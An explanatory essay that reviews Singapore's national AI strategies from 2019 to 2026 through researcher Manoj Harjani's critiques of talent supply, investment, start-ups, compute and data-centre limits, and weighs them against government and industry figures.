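# Manoj Harjani on Singapore's National AI Strategy and its 2023 Update

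## Singapore's two AI strategies and the government's case for them

Manoj Harjani is a research fellow at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), part of Nanyang Technological University, where he coordinates the Military Transformations Programme. Much of his writing on artificial intelligence concerns his own government's attempt to make Singapore a world centre for the technology. The government set out its plans in the National AI Strategy (NAIS) of November 2019 and its successor, NAIS 2.0, of December 2023. Since 2020, Harjani has asked whether a country with so little land, energy and labour can achieve the strategies' goals.

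He knows the government from the inside. According to RSIS, he began his career in the Singapore Public Service, at the Ministry of Trade and Industry and at the Centre for Strategic Futures, the government's foresight unit, where he worked on long-term trends and scenario planning. He also belonged to a team at the Public Service Division that set out to improve civil servants' digital skills. His assessment of the strategies is spread over five short texts:

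- November 2020, with Dymples Leong and Teo Yi-Ling. A year after the launch of NAIS, Harjani, Leong and Teo (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argued that US–China rivalry and the pandemic had changed the conditions for it, and that Singapore had to rethink how it would attract talent and investment from abroad.
- September 2021, with the independent researcher Hawyee Auyong. In RSIS's *Singapore's AI 'Living Lab'* (2021) the two called for AI safety regulations.
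- December 2021, with Teo Yi-Ling. RSIS's *The Paradox of Scaling AI* (2021) is a commentary on whether the goals of 2019 were still viable.
- Summer 2025, alone. Harjani's essay *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, questions whether existing laws and voluntary guidelines are enough.
- June 2026, alone. His chapter in *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific* (2026), a report that Karthik Nachiappan edited for the Institute of South Asian Studies, covers investment, talent, infrastructure and regulation together.

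The first three texts deal with the 2019 strategy. Harjani discusses NAIS 2.0 in the other two, but the 2025 essay is about regulation and has only one sentence on the new strategy. Most of his view of NAIS 2.0 as an industrial plan therefore comes from the other text, a five-page chapter.

### Five projects and a living laboratory

Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, presented NAIS as a step in Smart Nation, his government's programme to digitise public services and the economy. Smart Nation Singapore's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* set a goal for the country to lead by 2030 in "developing and deploying scalable, impactful AI solutions" in sectors that matter to its citizens and businesses. The government emphasised deployment and wanted companies to use the city as a "living laboratory", which Harjani and Auyong describe as a place to develop and test applications for eventual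 export. This makes sense for a country whose home market is too small to support many products by itself.

Officials picked nine sectors, including finance, manufacturing, healthcare and cybersecurity, and began with five national projects. One project, for example, dealt with freight. Port operators, hauliers and container depots ran separate systems, many processes were still manual, and trucks often earned money on only one leg of a trip. The government proposed to pool the jobs and let AI assign them to trucks as they came up, so that trucks would earn money on both legs. The competing companies would first have to cooperate through a common platform on which they trusted each other with data.

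The other four projects covered more familiar public business:

- helping to prevent and manage chronic diseases by predicting them
- strengthening border security while making clearance easier for travellers
- making municipal services quicker and more reliable
- helping teachers to adapt lessons and assessment to each student

Each project was to go through what the government called the AI deployment loop. Agencies and companies would define a problem, build and test a system, deploy it widely, and apply the lessons to the next, shorter round. The projects also had an industrial purpose, as the state hoped that acting as an early customer would give skilled people and firms a reason to stay.

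To support the projects, the government named five "enablers", or conditions it tries to supply: partnership between researchers, industry and government; talent and education; data; a trusted environment; and international collaboration. The list did not include compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models need), which was easy to leave out in 2019.

Both strategies rely heavily on two older institutions, AI Singapore and the Research, Innovation and Enterprise (RIE) plans. AI Singapore, which dates from 2017, is the national research and talent programme. The Civil Service College's *Powering Up AI Research in Singapore* describes the programme's task as bringing the country's research institutions together with AI start-ups and companies. It is funded through the RIE plans, the government's five-year budgets for research in all fields; the current plan runs from 2026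 to 2030. Harjani treats the RIE plans as the main channel for public investment in AI. The strategies are therefore mostly statements of priority, and readers have to look in another document to find what the state spends.

### From projects to systems

Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister and finance minister, launched NAIS 2.0 on 4 December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. In his speech, *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy*, Wong (2023) said that the government had consulted more than 300 experts and organisations. The new vision was "AI for the Public Good, for Singapore and the World". Its two goals were "excellence", meaning advanced work in a few selected areas, and "empowerment", meaning that ordinary people and businesses could use AI with confidence.

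The government described the change from the first strategy as three shifts.

In 2019 the Singapore government called AI a "golden opportunity". Its *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023) warned that a knowledge-intensive economy is especially exposed to AI, and said that workers and firms should set the pace themselves to avoid disruption. The change is mainly one of emphasis, since the government had already warned in 2019 that societies unable to adapt would fall behind.

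NAIS 2.0 shifts the focus from local to global. The five projects dealt with Singapore's own trucks, patients and checkpoints. NAIS 2.0 aims to address problems other countries share, such as population health and climate change, and to build closer ties with researchers and companies abroad.

The shift from projects to systems has the most practical content. Wong observed that many companies in Singapore used AI project by project or for single applications. The government proposed to work on all the conditions around AI use at once, which it grouped into ten enablers under three "systems", with fifteen actions for the next three to five years.

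The first system, Activity Drivers, consists of industry, government and research. Its main instrument is the AI Centre of Excellence, a company team in Singapore that owns AI products and builds new ones. Public research was to focus on responsible AI, resource-efficient AI and AI that reasons.

The second system, People and Communities, divides the workforce into creators, who do original work at the frontier, practitioners, who build and deploy AI systems, and users, who are everyone else. The government expected to recruit only a small number of creators and wanted 15,000 practitioners. The system also includes "Placemaking", the idea of providing a building where people who work on AI can meet by chance. The government modelled this on San Francisco.

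Infrastructure and Environment, the third system, covers compute, data, trust and Singapore's standing in international discussions. Compute had by now become a separate enabler. The government acknowledged that chips were in short supply worldwide and that data centres use power, water and land, all of which Singapore lacks.

### Why the government thinks a small state can do this

In the 2019 strategy, the government argued that technologies are often ready before their users are, and that the bottleneck is "our ability to redesign processes, systems, and regulation to deploy them". If that is right, a country's size matters less than it seems to. A large country may have better laboratories and still take years to get its hospitals, ports and regulators to change how they work. Singapore has only one level of government to persuade, and much of what needs redesigning already belongs to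 the state.

Lee conceded in his foreword that Singapore lacks the scale of large markets and research systems, but argued that it could make up for this if government, industry and researchers worked together. In support, Smart Nation Singapore noted that the state has invested in information technology since its national computerisation drive of the 1980s and funded AI research early, and that the population is educated and comfortable with technology. Officials also promised to build their own capability in some fields and use other countries' advances in the rest.

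Wong made the same case in 2023 but was more realistic about the competition. He said that "every leading city in the world today wants to be an AI hub" and that Singapore "cannot compete head-on in terms of size or fiscal resources". It could instead offer a skilled workforce, a highly connected society and a trusted setting "where things work, and where we can make things happen". He wanted regulation to leave room for experimentation within guard rails, and thought that requiring developers to first prove their systems harmless would stifle innovation.

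The government's premise looks sound. In its 2026 update to the strategy, the Government of Singapore cites a McKinsey survey's finding that most businesses using AI are still experimenting and few have seen returns across the whole enterprise. Models improved greatly between 2019 and 2026, so if organisations are still struggling to profit from them, the bottleneck is probably where the government said it was.

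There is also decent evidence that Singapore can move quickly where the state is in charge. More than 80% of public officers have used Pair, an AI assistant built for the civil service, and over 73,000 use it each month. Rapid adoption is harder to achieve among private firms. The share of small and medium-sized enterprises using AI more than tripled from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024, but about six in seven still did not use it. Among larger firms, the share rose from 44.0% to 62.5% over the same period.

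The Tony Blair Institute's *From Strategy to Synergy* (2023) calls the first strategy largely successful, citing Singapore's third place in the Global AI Index of 2023 and second place in the Government AI Readiness Index of 2022. These rankings are weak evidence of the strategy's success because they compare countries' general standing. A country can rank high without meeting a specific goal, such as having trucks carry paying loads in both directions.

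The harder problem is that the argument from coordination supports only half of Singapore's ambition. A well-organised government can put AI into its own ministries and hospitals, but becoming a global hub depends on people it has no such authority over, such as a chip designer in California or a researcher choosing between Singapore and London. NAIS 2.0 increased this dependence. In it, the Government of Singapore argued that serious innovation now needs capability not only in applications but also in models and infrastructure, where scale matters most. Harjani's doubts, beginning with the 2020 commentary on talent and investment, are mainly about the goal of becoming a global hub.

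### The National AI Council and the 2026 update

In February 2026 the government set up a National AI Council under Wong, by then prime minister. *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026), a factsheet from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), describes the council's job as providing strategic direction and driving the AI agenda. On 20 May the minister, Josephine Teo, announced ten refreshed priorities for NAIS 2.0, one for each enabler.

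The government kept the vision, the three systems and the ten enablers, renaming one enabler, but changed the work under each heading.

| Enabler | Actions in NAIS 2.0 (2023) | Priority in the 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | AI Centres of Excellence; more start-up accelerators | National AI Missions in four sectors; wider adoption across industry |
| Government | A more productive public service | AI as a routine part of public work; deeper change in high-impact areas |
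| Research | New national research plans | Fundamental and applied research; a stronger supply of researchers |
| Talent | Recruit top creators; reach 15,000 practitioners | Continue both; add "AI bilingual" professionals |
| Capabilities | Adoption by enterprises; training by sector | AI literacy for all ages and job roles; job redesign |
| Placemaking (now Ecosystem Integration) | A physical site for the AI community | Collaboration across institutions, sectors and borders |
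| Compute | Significantly more high-performance compute | Sufficient compute within sustainability goals; more efficient AI |
| Data | Privacy-enhancing technologies; government data for the public good | The right datasets for particular sectors |
| Trusted Environment | Suitable regulation; better AI security | Sustained governance; more public confidence |
| Leader in Thought and Action | International partnerships | A trusted hub for exchange between countries |

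The government regards the change under Talent as the biggest. In 2023 it concentrated on people who make AI systems. It now puts more weight on "AI bilingual" workers, who know a profession well and have learned enough AI to change how that profession works. The training will start with accountants and lawyers. This emphasis fits the original premise about bottlenecks better than counting engineers does. The government renamed Placemaking after a pilot site, Lorong AI, drew more than 4,000 attendees to over 150 events in its first year and officials decided that the connections mattered more than the building. Under Compute, the wording has changed from "significantly increase" to the more modest "sufficient access".

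Harjani's June 2026 chapter discusses neither the update nor the council. Timing probably explains why he leaves out the update, since the latest source he cites dates from early March. He ends by suggesting that Singapore will have to keep reinventing itself and that a "NAIS 3.0" may have different objectives and actions. For now, the government has chosen to revise the second strategy instead of writing a third.

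Harjani quotes Prime Minister Wong, who said in his Budget speech of 12 February 2026 that Singapore must "go beyond individual pilots and isolated experiments". Harjani takes this as a sign that the familiar approach may not be enough. Wong's remark also suggests that the shift from projects to systems, which the government had announced more than two years earlier, was still far from complete.

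## Whether the state can build an AI hub

Harjani doubts that a method that worked for Singapore in other industries will work in AI. His 2026 chapter for Nachiappan's report describes a "familiar playbook" in which the state spends public money, coordinates closely with industry, and attracts foreign firms and skilled people. He thinks Singapore's traditional strengths may not be enough, partly because AI needs resources the country lacks and partly because of geopolitics.

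Harjani does not compare AI with an earlier industry, such as finance or shipping, so it is hard to tell which parts of the playbook he thinks have stopped working. His individual claims are easier to check, and he and his co-authors give figures for several of them.

### Talent and money from abroad

The first doubt was whether Singapore could attract enough people and money from abroad. In 2020, Harjani and colleagues warned about US–China rivalry and the pandemic, and called global flows of talent and investment essential to the goals of the 2019 strategy. Officials had chosen to depend on these flows. According to SMU City Perspectives' *Singapore's national AI strategy*, Huang Jue Jing of the National AI Office thought the next task was to bring in top researchers from around the world, because their teams would come with them. Other governments' decisions could disrupt such a plan.

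The rivalry between the United States and China continued after the pandemic. In his 2025 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Harjani expected Singapore to find it harder to stay open to both countries' technology as they closed themselves off from each other. A year later, he wrote that neutrality "seems quaint", given how deeply everyone depends on the same AI supply chain.

So far, though, firms from both the United States and China have kept coming. The Economic Development Board (EDB), which courts foreign investors, republished a July 2024 Fortune article on Singapore's hope of becoming a kind of digital Switzerland. According to EDB's *Singapore's AI ambitions*, the country had partly succeeded. Its data centres served Amazon and Microsoft as well as Alibaba and China Telecom, and its leading start-ups had investors from both countries. The rivalry may even have helped, since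 it gives Chinese companies that want customers elsewhere a reason to run their business from a city both sides trust.

By May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research Asia and the start-ups Sierra, Cognition and AMI Labs had bases in Singapore. More than 70 companies had opened AI Centres of Excellence.

This is good evidence against the strongest reading of the 2020 warning, that the flows would stop. It is weaker evidence of a hub, because the centres do very different things. The technology group Sea trains its own foundation models for its shopping platform, Shopee. Oracle's centre lets other companies train their teams and experiment on cloud systems. Each counts as one centre, though a country would lose much more if Sea's closed.

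### The 13% test

In a December 2021 commentary for RSIS, Harjani and Teo noted that the state had earmarked about S$500 million for AI-related projects in the 2021 financial year, or 13% of the estimated S$3.8 billion for information and communications technology (ICT). They wrote that AI's intended role as a driving force of Smart Nation was "not yet evident" in how the government allocated its resources. They also found it unclear how much AI Singapore would receive from the RIE plan launched in 2020, on top of the S$150 million promised for its first five years. They wanted the government's spending to match its rhetoric more closely.

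The figures are sound and match *Increased ICT spending in FY2021 to accelerate Government digitalisation* (2021), an announcement from the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds and buys much of the state's software. The inference is shakier, because Harjani and Teo do not say what share would have been high enough, and a government has to pay for networks and security whatever it thinks of AI. GovTech expected to spend S$2.7 billion of the total on digital services. If all the AI projects fell within that sum, they made up nearly a fifth of it, which seems like quite a lot for a year before ChatGPT existed.

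Procurement also leaves out much of what the state does itself. GovTech had already built shared platforms for video analytics, language processing and fraud detection, so an agency could start using AI without signing a large contract. Government engineers were also taking on more of the work in projects with vendors. In what GovTech calls co-development, they may build one component of a system while a company builds another. GovTech's *Government's FY22 ICT spending to hold steady, close to $4 billion* (2022) reports that such projects made up about 11% of the total in the 2020 financial year. Its *Government projected to spend more than $3 billion on ICT in FY23* (2023) gives a projected share of 45%.

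Later procurement figures do not allow a clean comparison with 2021. For 2022, GovTech grouped AI with sensors and data science, and expected spending on the group to rise in one year from S$0.79 billion to S$2 billion, or from 21% to 53% of all ICT procurement. The group was so broad that one of GovTech's examples was a system for managing schools' energy and water use. In GovTech's *FY24* (2024), the agency announced S$3.3 billion of procurement, including S$2.1 billion for infrastructure, but gave no figure for AI.

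There is better evidence in what civil servants do with the technology. Most of them have used the Pair assistant, and they have also created more than 31,000 custom bots on another government platform, AIBots. The bots are a poor measure by themselves, since an officer can make one in an afternoon and never open it again. Results from particular agencies are more useful, and the Singapore government reports three from its AI incubator:

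- The Urban Redevelopment Authority halved the time it takes to draft tender conditions for state land.
- The Land Transport Authority cut its reporting time for security vulnerabilities from two weeks per system to one day.
- The Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority more than doubled its capacity to check companies' financial statements.

The government chose these examples and does not say how many of the incubator's 60 or more trial projects reached full use. Services for the public are also moving more slowly than internal tools. A chatbot that helps citizens find government schemes was still in beta testing in August 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026), and officials said it would not replace helplines or staff.

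Even with those reservations, the 2021 complaint now looks out of date as a description of the civil service, because the state has become a serious user of AI. It is harder to show whether the state's demand has helped to create an industry, and procurement shares would not be enough to show it.

### Research money and the missing unicorns

Harjani puts the RIE plan for 2026 to 2030 at S$37 billion, which covers far more than AI. For AI alone, the Singapore government reports a commitment of more than S$1 billion between 2025 and 2030, to pay for public research and to develop talent.

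S$1 billion is about 2.7% of S$37 billion. This ratio is rough, because the two periods differ by a year and some AI spending, such as a hospital's research on AI diagnosis, may be funded under health. Still, the money the government has set aside specifically for AI research is much closer to S$1 billion than to S$37 billion.

According to the Asia Society, Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister, announced S$500 million for AI in November 2019 under the RIE plan that ended in 2020. The new commitment is about twice as large, before inflation. It is also only about twice what GovTech planned to spend on AI for the public sector in 2021 alone. That balance makes sense for a government that has always cared more about deploying technology than inventing it.

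Harjani also writes, citing the data firm PitchBook, that Singapore produced no AI "unicorns" (private companies worth over US$1 billion) between 2023 and 2025. Generative AI took off in this period, and the state had supported start-ups generously, including with direct investments by its sovereign wealth funds. He takes this as a sign of the local industry's limits.

The finding is worth taking seriously, but it is narrow. It excludes companies that passed US$1 billion before 2023 and listed companies, however much AI they develop. The rule on listed companies leaves out Sea and Grab, two of the strongest examples in the government's own account. Companies that start elsewhere and then open an office or move their headquarters to Singapore are harder to classify. Sierra and Cognition are American companies with bases in Singapore, so they don't count as firms that Singapore produced. If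 a foreign founder moves the whole company there, whether it counts depends on whether companies are classified by where they began or where they are now. Valuations also reflect investors' hopes, and in a country of about six million people, one or two funding rounds could have changed the result from zero.

The count is therefore better evidence of Singapore's success as a hub where the world's companies come to work than as one where new companies start and grow until they compete abroad. By the first standard, the playbook still works. The Fortune article called it an open question whether any of Singapore's young AI companies would compete abroad, and PitchBook's figures give no reason to think the question was settled by the end of 2025.

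Good conditions for start-ups have not been enough. *Examining Singapore's AI Progress* (Goode, Kim and Deng, 2023), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found an environment "conducive to growing AI startups". The government has since supported 165 AI start-ups through five accelerator programmes it runs with large American technology companies, but it says only that some of these start-ups have revenue.

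The government seems to agree that the difficulty comes later, when a company needs to expand. Frontier Enterprise's *Key enterprise tech takeaways from Singapore Budget 2026* reports that the government will put S$1 billion into Startup SG Equity, a scheme for investing in young companies, and open it to those at the growth stage. Public money is again filling a gap left by private investors. This may work, but a growing company needs more than money, and a small home market is harder to fix than a lack of funding.

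### Rankings and private investment

Harjani's own writing contains most of the evidence against his doubts. He begins the 2026 chapter with Singapore's high ranking in an international index and accepts that the country must be doing something right. The table combines the rankings he cites with others from the Tony Blair Institute and the Singapore government.

| Measure | Singapore's place | What it compares |
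|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index | 2nd in 2022; 7th of 195 in 2025 | How well prepared governments are to use AI |
| Global AI Index | 3rd in 2023, 2024 and 2025 | Investment, innovation and implementation |
| Global AI Vibrancy ranking | 6th of 36 in 2024 | Countries' overall AI activity |
| AI City Index | 1st of 100 in 2025 | Cities |
| Microsoft's AI diffusion ranking | 2nd in 2025 | How widely people use AI |
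| AI patents | 7th in 2023 | Patents granted per 100,000 inhabitants |
| Private AI investment | 10th for 2013 to 2024 | Total sums |

These results are impressive, and so many different measures are unlikely to all be wrong about a country's general standing. But they mostly describe conditions and activity. The research part of the Global AI Index, for example, covers the quantity and quality of publications, technical breakthroughs and the strength of universities. A country could do well on all of these even if its best graduates founded their companies in California.

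Policy also affects some of the measures directly. Goode and colleagues note that Singapore now processes patents much faster, which may have raised the number granted even if its researchers are no more inventive. Similarly, the fall from second to seventh in the readiness index does not show that Singapore got worse, because other governments may have improved or the compilers may have changed their method.

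Private investment bears more directly on Harjani's question, because investors lose money if they are wrong. His 2025 essay puts the total at US$7.27 billion between 2013 and 2024, or roughly US$1,200 per person. Singapore ranks tenth in absolute terms, which is remarkable for such a small country.

Singapore is far behind the leader, the United States. In their introduction to the 2026 report, Nachiappan and Dandy Rafitrandi put private AI investment in the United States at nearly US$286 billion in 2025 alone, about 39 times what Singapore attracted in twelve years. Singapore's total also starts six years before its first AI strategy. It can't be used to credit the strategy with any of the investment, because a single cumulative figure doesn't show how much investment rose after 2019 or how much would have come anyway.

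### From pilots to national missions

In his February 2026 Budget speech, Prime Minister Wong called for Singapore to go beyond pilots and said it must "organise at a national level and move with speed and scale". His plan was a set of national AI Missions in advanced manufacturing, financial services, connectivity (air, sea and land transport) and healthcare, which together produced around 40% of Singapore's GDP in 2025. The National AI Council is in charge of the effort.

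The Missions differ from the five national projects of 2019 mainly in scope. The earlier projects each addressed a single problem, such as matching trucks with freight, whereas the Missions aim to change how whole industries work. The government will first publish difficult problems from each sector, hoping that leading AI companies will want to solve them. Those companies would bring skilled people and test their products in Singapore's hospitals, banks and ports before selling them elsewhere. Each success should make the country more attractive to the next company, a process the government calls a "flywheel".

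The Missions are a better answer to Harjani than another round of grants would have been. They use resources the state can organise at home to attract people outside its control. Many cities can offer a tax break or an office, but far fewer can offer an integrated public health system with many years of patient records, or a port and an airport that are among the busiest in the world.

The approach should be easiest in healthcare and transport, where public bodies run or oversee much of the system. In manufacturing and finance, multinational companies with head offices elsewhere often make the important decisions. A healthcare product designed around one well-organised system may also not fit a messier one abroad.

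The government has also tried to help companies move from trials to contracts. In *FY2026 MOF Committee of Supply Debate Speech*, Shawn Huang told Parliament about the Innovative Procurement Partnership, which the finance ministry introduced in 2025. Under the partnership, agencies test a new product with a company and assure it of a chance to scale up after the pilot. This matters more to a start-up than the government's overall spending on AI, because having a large public customer can help the start-up win others.

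Much now depends on how well officials carry out the plan. GovInsider's *Budget 2026 ushers in mission-led mandates for the 'year of whole-of-government outcomes'* argues that the main difficulty will be cultural and that success depends on public officers. GovTech is also reorganising, and CNA's *GovTech cuts 93 jobs in 'first phase' of transition* (2026) reports that the agency expects to let about 300 people go over two years, or 7% to 9% of its staff. Its chairman denied that AI was behind the cuts and described them as a change of operating model, according to Low (2026), in *GovTech retrenches 93 staff in first phase of agency's 2-year workforce transformation*. CNA's *GovTech must keep renewing capabilities, will continue to support retrenched officers* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Wong told the agency's anniversary dinner in November that policymakers and technologists needed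 to work together much earlier. That he still had to ask for this nearly seven years after the first strategy suggests that the state has been slow to bring the two groups together.

The government has set some targets for wider adoption, such as helping 10,000 enterprises move from experimenting with AI to using it routinely over three years. Its May update gives no comparable numbers or deadlines for the four Missions. Until the government publishes them, a Mission could produce many partnerships without resolving Harjani's question about the playbook.

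## Whether talent and compute can match the ambition

The Missions will need engineers to build AI systems, workers in each industry who know how to use them, and computing power to run them. Harjani thinks Singapore is short of all three. The government partly agrees and has set separate targets for engineers and industry workers.

### Builders and "bilingual" workers

The older target, set in 2023, is 15,000 AI practitioners, such as data scientists and machine-learning engineers. HRD's *Country launches updated National AI Strategy* says the government wanted to triple their number within three to five years. The Government of Singapore's 2026 update gives the period as five years, which would end in December 2028.

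Practitioners need long technical training. AI Singapore runs a nine-month apprenticeship built around projects that companies commissioned, and firms such as Microsoft and Singtel offer placements. Universities and polytechnics supply graduates. In NAIS 2.0, the government promised to keep welcoming foreign specialists, whose continued arrival Harjani and his colleagues had questioned in 2020.

The newer target is to make 100,000 workers, or about one in 40 people working in Singapore, "bilingual" in AI and their own field by 2029. VNA's *Singapore to train 100,000 AI-savvy workers by 2029* (2026) gives accountants, receptionists, nurses and lawyers as examples.

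To train them, officials are extending the TechSkills Accelerator (TeSA) beyond technical jobs for the first time. People Matters reports that the scheme has moved more than 24,300 mid-career workers into technical roles since 2016. Professional bodies are helping to develop courses for accountants and lawyers, and courses for marketing and human resources will follow. Teo, the digital minister, compares the task to learning a language, in which each profession has its own "minimum vocabulary" of AI.

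The second target is much easier to reach if finishing a short course is enough to make someone bilingual. In 2025 alone, more than 105,000 people took AI-related courses supported by SkillsFuture, the national training scheme, according to the Ministry of Education's *Take-Up Rate of Skillsfuture-Supported AI-Related Training Course* (2026). At that rate, the government could meet its three-year target in about a year. BritCham Singapore's *Singapore to monitor employment, wage growth as it rolls out AI programme* suggests that officials will also look at jobs and pay. Those are better measures than attendance, though both also depend on the economy.

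### How many practitioners there are

Singapore began with about 5,000 practitioners, a figure Teo discusses in Fortune's *Singapore is upskilling 15,000 lawyers, doctors, and accountants in AI*. EDB's *Singapore doubles down on AI with 800 new training spaces* reports that in May 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the technology industry, put the pool at more than 6,000 "AI professionals". The 2026 update mentions "good momentum" but gives no new count.

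If IMDA was counting the same people, the pool grew by roughly 1,000 in the first year and a half. To reach 15,000, it would then have to grow by about 9,000 in the next three and a half years, three or four times as fast. This estimate is rough because the figures are rounded, but Singapore was clearly well behind a steady path to the target.

The specialist programmes are too small to close the gap. The AI Singapore apprenticeship has produced just over 600 graduates, according to *Using artificial intelligence to build a world-leading science and research ecosystem* (Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid, 2026). IMDA announced 800 more training places in 2025, half at AI Singapore and half at companies. Even if all 800 trainees became practitioners, they would make up less than a tenth of the 9,000 still needed. MDDI told Parliament that TeSA, a much larger programme, had helped more than 8,000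 mid-career workers into technology roles in three years, but those roles include software and cloud jobs as well as AI engineering.

Meeting the national target will therefore depend mostly on employers. NCS, a technology services company owned by Singtel, plans to more than triple its AI specialists to over 300 in two years through hiring and retraining (Chong, 2026, *Singtel's NCS to more than triple AI specialist workforce to over 300*). Retraining helps the national target more, because a specialist hired from another Singapore company adds nothing to the total.

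Singapore has plenty of people to retrain. Young (2026) reports in *Singapore's tech workforce grows 4% as 2025 digital economy hits S$144.1 billion* that the country had 222,200 tech professionals in 2025, so 9,000 new practitioners would be about 4% of them. Many software engineers already build products on AI models, and the final count will depend partly on how many of them officials count as practitioners.

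### A shortage of experience

Harjani's case for a shortage rests on a survey that ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, published in February 2026. In his chapter for Nachiappan, he reports that employers worldwide found AI skills the hardest to hire. In Singapore, the two hardest were AI model and application development, and AI literacy. He doesn't give the number of employers surveyed or the wording of the question. The result is also a ranking, so some skill would come first even if hiring were easy. In its headline for the Singapore results, ManpowerGroup wrote that AI skills had become the hardest to find "even as talent scarcity eases".

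Other evidence for a shortage is mixed. Forbes and colleagues agree with Harjani that talent shortages "remain acute" and add that Singapore still relies heavily on foreign expertise. But the median monthly wage for tech jobs rose only from S$7,950 in 2024 to S$8,000 in 2025, which is evidence against a general shortage of tech workers. That median covers every kind of tech job, so pay for AI specialists may have risen much faster.

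New graduates have also found it harder to get work. Young (2026), in *AI reshaping and creating Singapore jobs, but lack of experience a hurdle*, reports that 75% of data science and analytics graduates from the National University of Singapore found full-time jobs, down from 80% a year earlier. Employers wanted people who had already used AI in a real business.

Job advertisements support the same conclusion. The Skills and Workforce Development Agency (SWDA), the government's new body for training and employment, examined more than 300,000 postings a year. AsiaOne's *About 60% of AI-linked job postings in 2025 were for non-tech roles* (2026) reports that the share of middle and senior postings that mentioned AI skills rose from 3.8% in 2022 to 4.4% in 2025, while the share for junior roles stayed at about 3.4%.

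These figures suggest that Singapore has a shortage of experienced people and some difficulty employing beginners. Harjani does not make this distinction, but it strengthens his doubt about the 15,000 target. A government can add classroom places quickly, but experience takes years and depends on companies giving beginners real work. That makes the apprenticeships and company placements the most promising part of the plan, though they are small.

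Xinhua's *Singapore's digital economy grows to 112 bln USD in 2025* (2026) reports that 86% of workers used AI at work in 2026, up from 78% the year before. If employers still struggle to find AI literacy, they must want more than the ability to type a question into a chatbot. SWDA's list of what workers need to know includes when to rely on AI and when to question its output. An accountant or lawyer can judge this better than a newcomer to the field, which supports the government's decision to train people who already know their profession.

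### Training for jobs that are still changing

Harjani also doubts that anyone knows exactly what to train people for. Companies and workers are still experimenting with AI while schools and training providers try to keep up. The government's own plans support this view. It now wants to retrain 40,000 tech professionals over three years to move from writing code to directing systems of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Few people would have designed such a course in 2023, and parts of it may be out of date before all 40,000 finish.

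Shorter courses would limit the damage. The government also plans to give people who take selected courses six months of free access to premium AI tools, so they can keep practising on current products. A harder problem is that AI can take over the simple tasks junior staff used to learn on. SWDA warns in its report that employers will have to create other ways for them to learn. If employers don't, the shortage of experienced people could get worse even as more people take courses.

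In his 2025 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Harjani uses DBS, Singapore's largest bank, as an example of AI displacing workers. DBS planned to cut about 4,000 temporary and contract roles over three years as it adopted AI, and expected to create about 1,000 AI-related jobs. Harjani thought it unclear how far the people who lost their roles could adapt to the new ones.

One bank's plan can't show what will happen across the economy. Nationally, the number of tech professionals grew by 3.8% in 2025, with faster growth in industries such as finance and manufacturing than in the technology sector. But this growth is little comfort to the 4,000, because hiring a data engineer at one company does not help a contract worker who has left another.

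The example also shows a weakness in the government's plans. Much of its support reaches workers through their employers, such as grants for redesigning jobs and the company training committees set up with the unions. A permanent employee at DBS can benefit from both, but a contract worker whose role ends has no employer to redesign the job and will depend on general help with retraining and job searches. The government has promised extra support for workers at risk through a council it runs with unions and employers. In August 2026, it also announced job and training places for graduates and mid-career workers moving into technology. Xinhua's *Singapore curates 2,000 AI job, training opportunities* (2026) gives the total as almost 2,000, about half the number of roles that one bank planned to cut.

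### Land, power and water

Harjani calls Singapore's lack of physical resources a severe constraint on its digital infrastructure. The government paused approvals for new data centres from 2019 to 2022. Harjani explains that it was short of land and wanted to limit the strain on energy and water.

In its 2024 Green Data Centre Roadmap, IMDA offered at least 300 megawatts of additional data centre capacity in the near term, on top of about 1,400 megawatts already in operation, and more for operators that used green energy. Harjani stresses that the offer came with strict requirements. The government still rations new capacity through calls for applications, weighing each proposal's economic value and sustainability. It is now running the second call and plans a Digital Infrastructure Act that would raise the minimum sustainability standards for data centres.

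An increase of 300 megawatts is only about a fifth of existing capacity, but it could power more than 200,000 Nvidia H100s if nothing else used it. The H100, a standard AI chip in 2023, needs a little over one kilowatt, including its share of the server. However, AI has to share the new capacity with banking, video, shopping and everything else that runs in data centres.

The government's reply to this scarcity has three parts:

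- Public researchers will work on AI that needs less computing for the same result. This should help, although people may respond to cheaper AI by using more of it.
- The National Supercomputing Centre will add a new machine, ASPIRE 2B, for research. Its existing ASPIRE 2A+ has 320 H100 chips. Forbes and colleagues put public commitments to high-performance computing and shared data infrastructure at more than S$500 million.
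- The new machine will form part of a national platform that can also draw on commercial cloud services and partner centres abroad when demand rises.

The third part is a change from NAIS 2.0, in which the government wanted "reliable, localised access" to high-performance compute. It still wants local capacity but now openly plans to use machines in other countries too.

Private companies will supply far more compute than the state. Amazon's cloud business expects its investment in Singapore to reach S$23.5 billion by 2028, and Microsoft is on track to invest S$7 billion by 2029. Not all of this money will go to AI chips, since both figures include ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's also covers its operations. But the investments show that limits on land and power have not driven the largest providers away.

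### Whether Singapore needs its own compute

Harjani treats infrastructure as one of the things competitiveness depends on, but he does not separate training AI models from running them. His argument is much stronger for training. A company that trains a leading model needs many thousands of chips working together for months. It can then copy the finished model to a data centre almost anywhere. Running the model for one user takes far less computing, and a data centre in another country can usually answer with a delay too short to notice.

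For a country that mainly deploys AI, reliable access to compute therefore matters more than owning a lot of it. Singapore's experience supports this, since AI use kept rising while the government was still rationing data-centre capacity. By 2025, 23.4% of small and medium-sized firms and 70.4% of large ones used AI. More than 350 companies have also joined a S$150 million government scheme that offers cloud credits, AI tools and advice. Most small firms still don't use AI, but a shortage of local chips is unlikely to be the main reason, because they can rent access over the internet.

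Some uses do need computers in Singapore. A hospital may not be allowed to send patient records abroad, and a port can't let its cranes stop because an undersea cable has failed. The National University Health System has already used the national supercomputers to develop RUSSELL-GPT, a tool that assigns standard codes to medical documents. Singapore needs secure and dependable local capacity for such uses, but it doesn't have to compete with the United States in building data centres to provide it.

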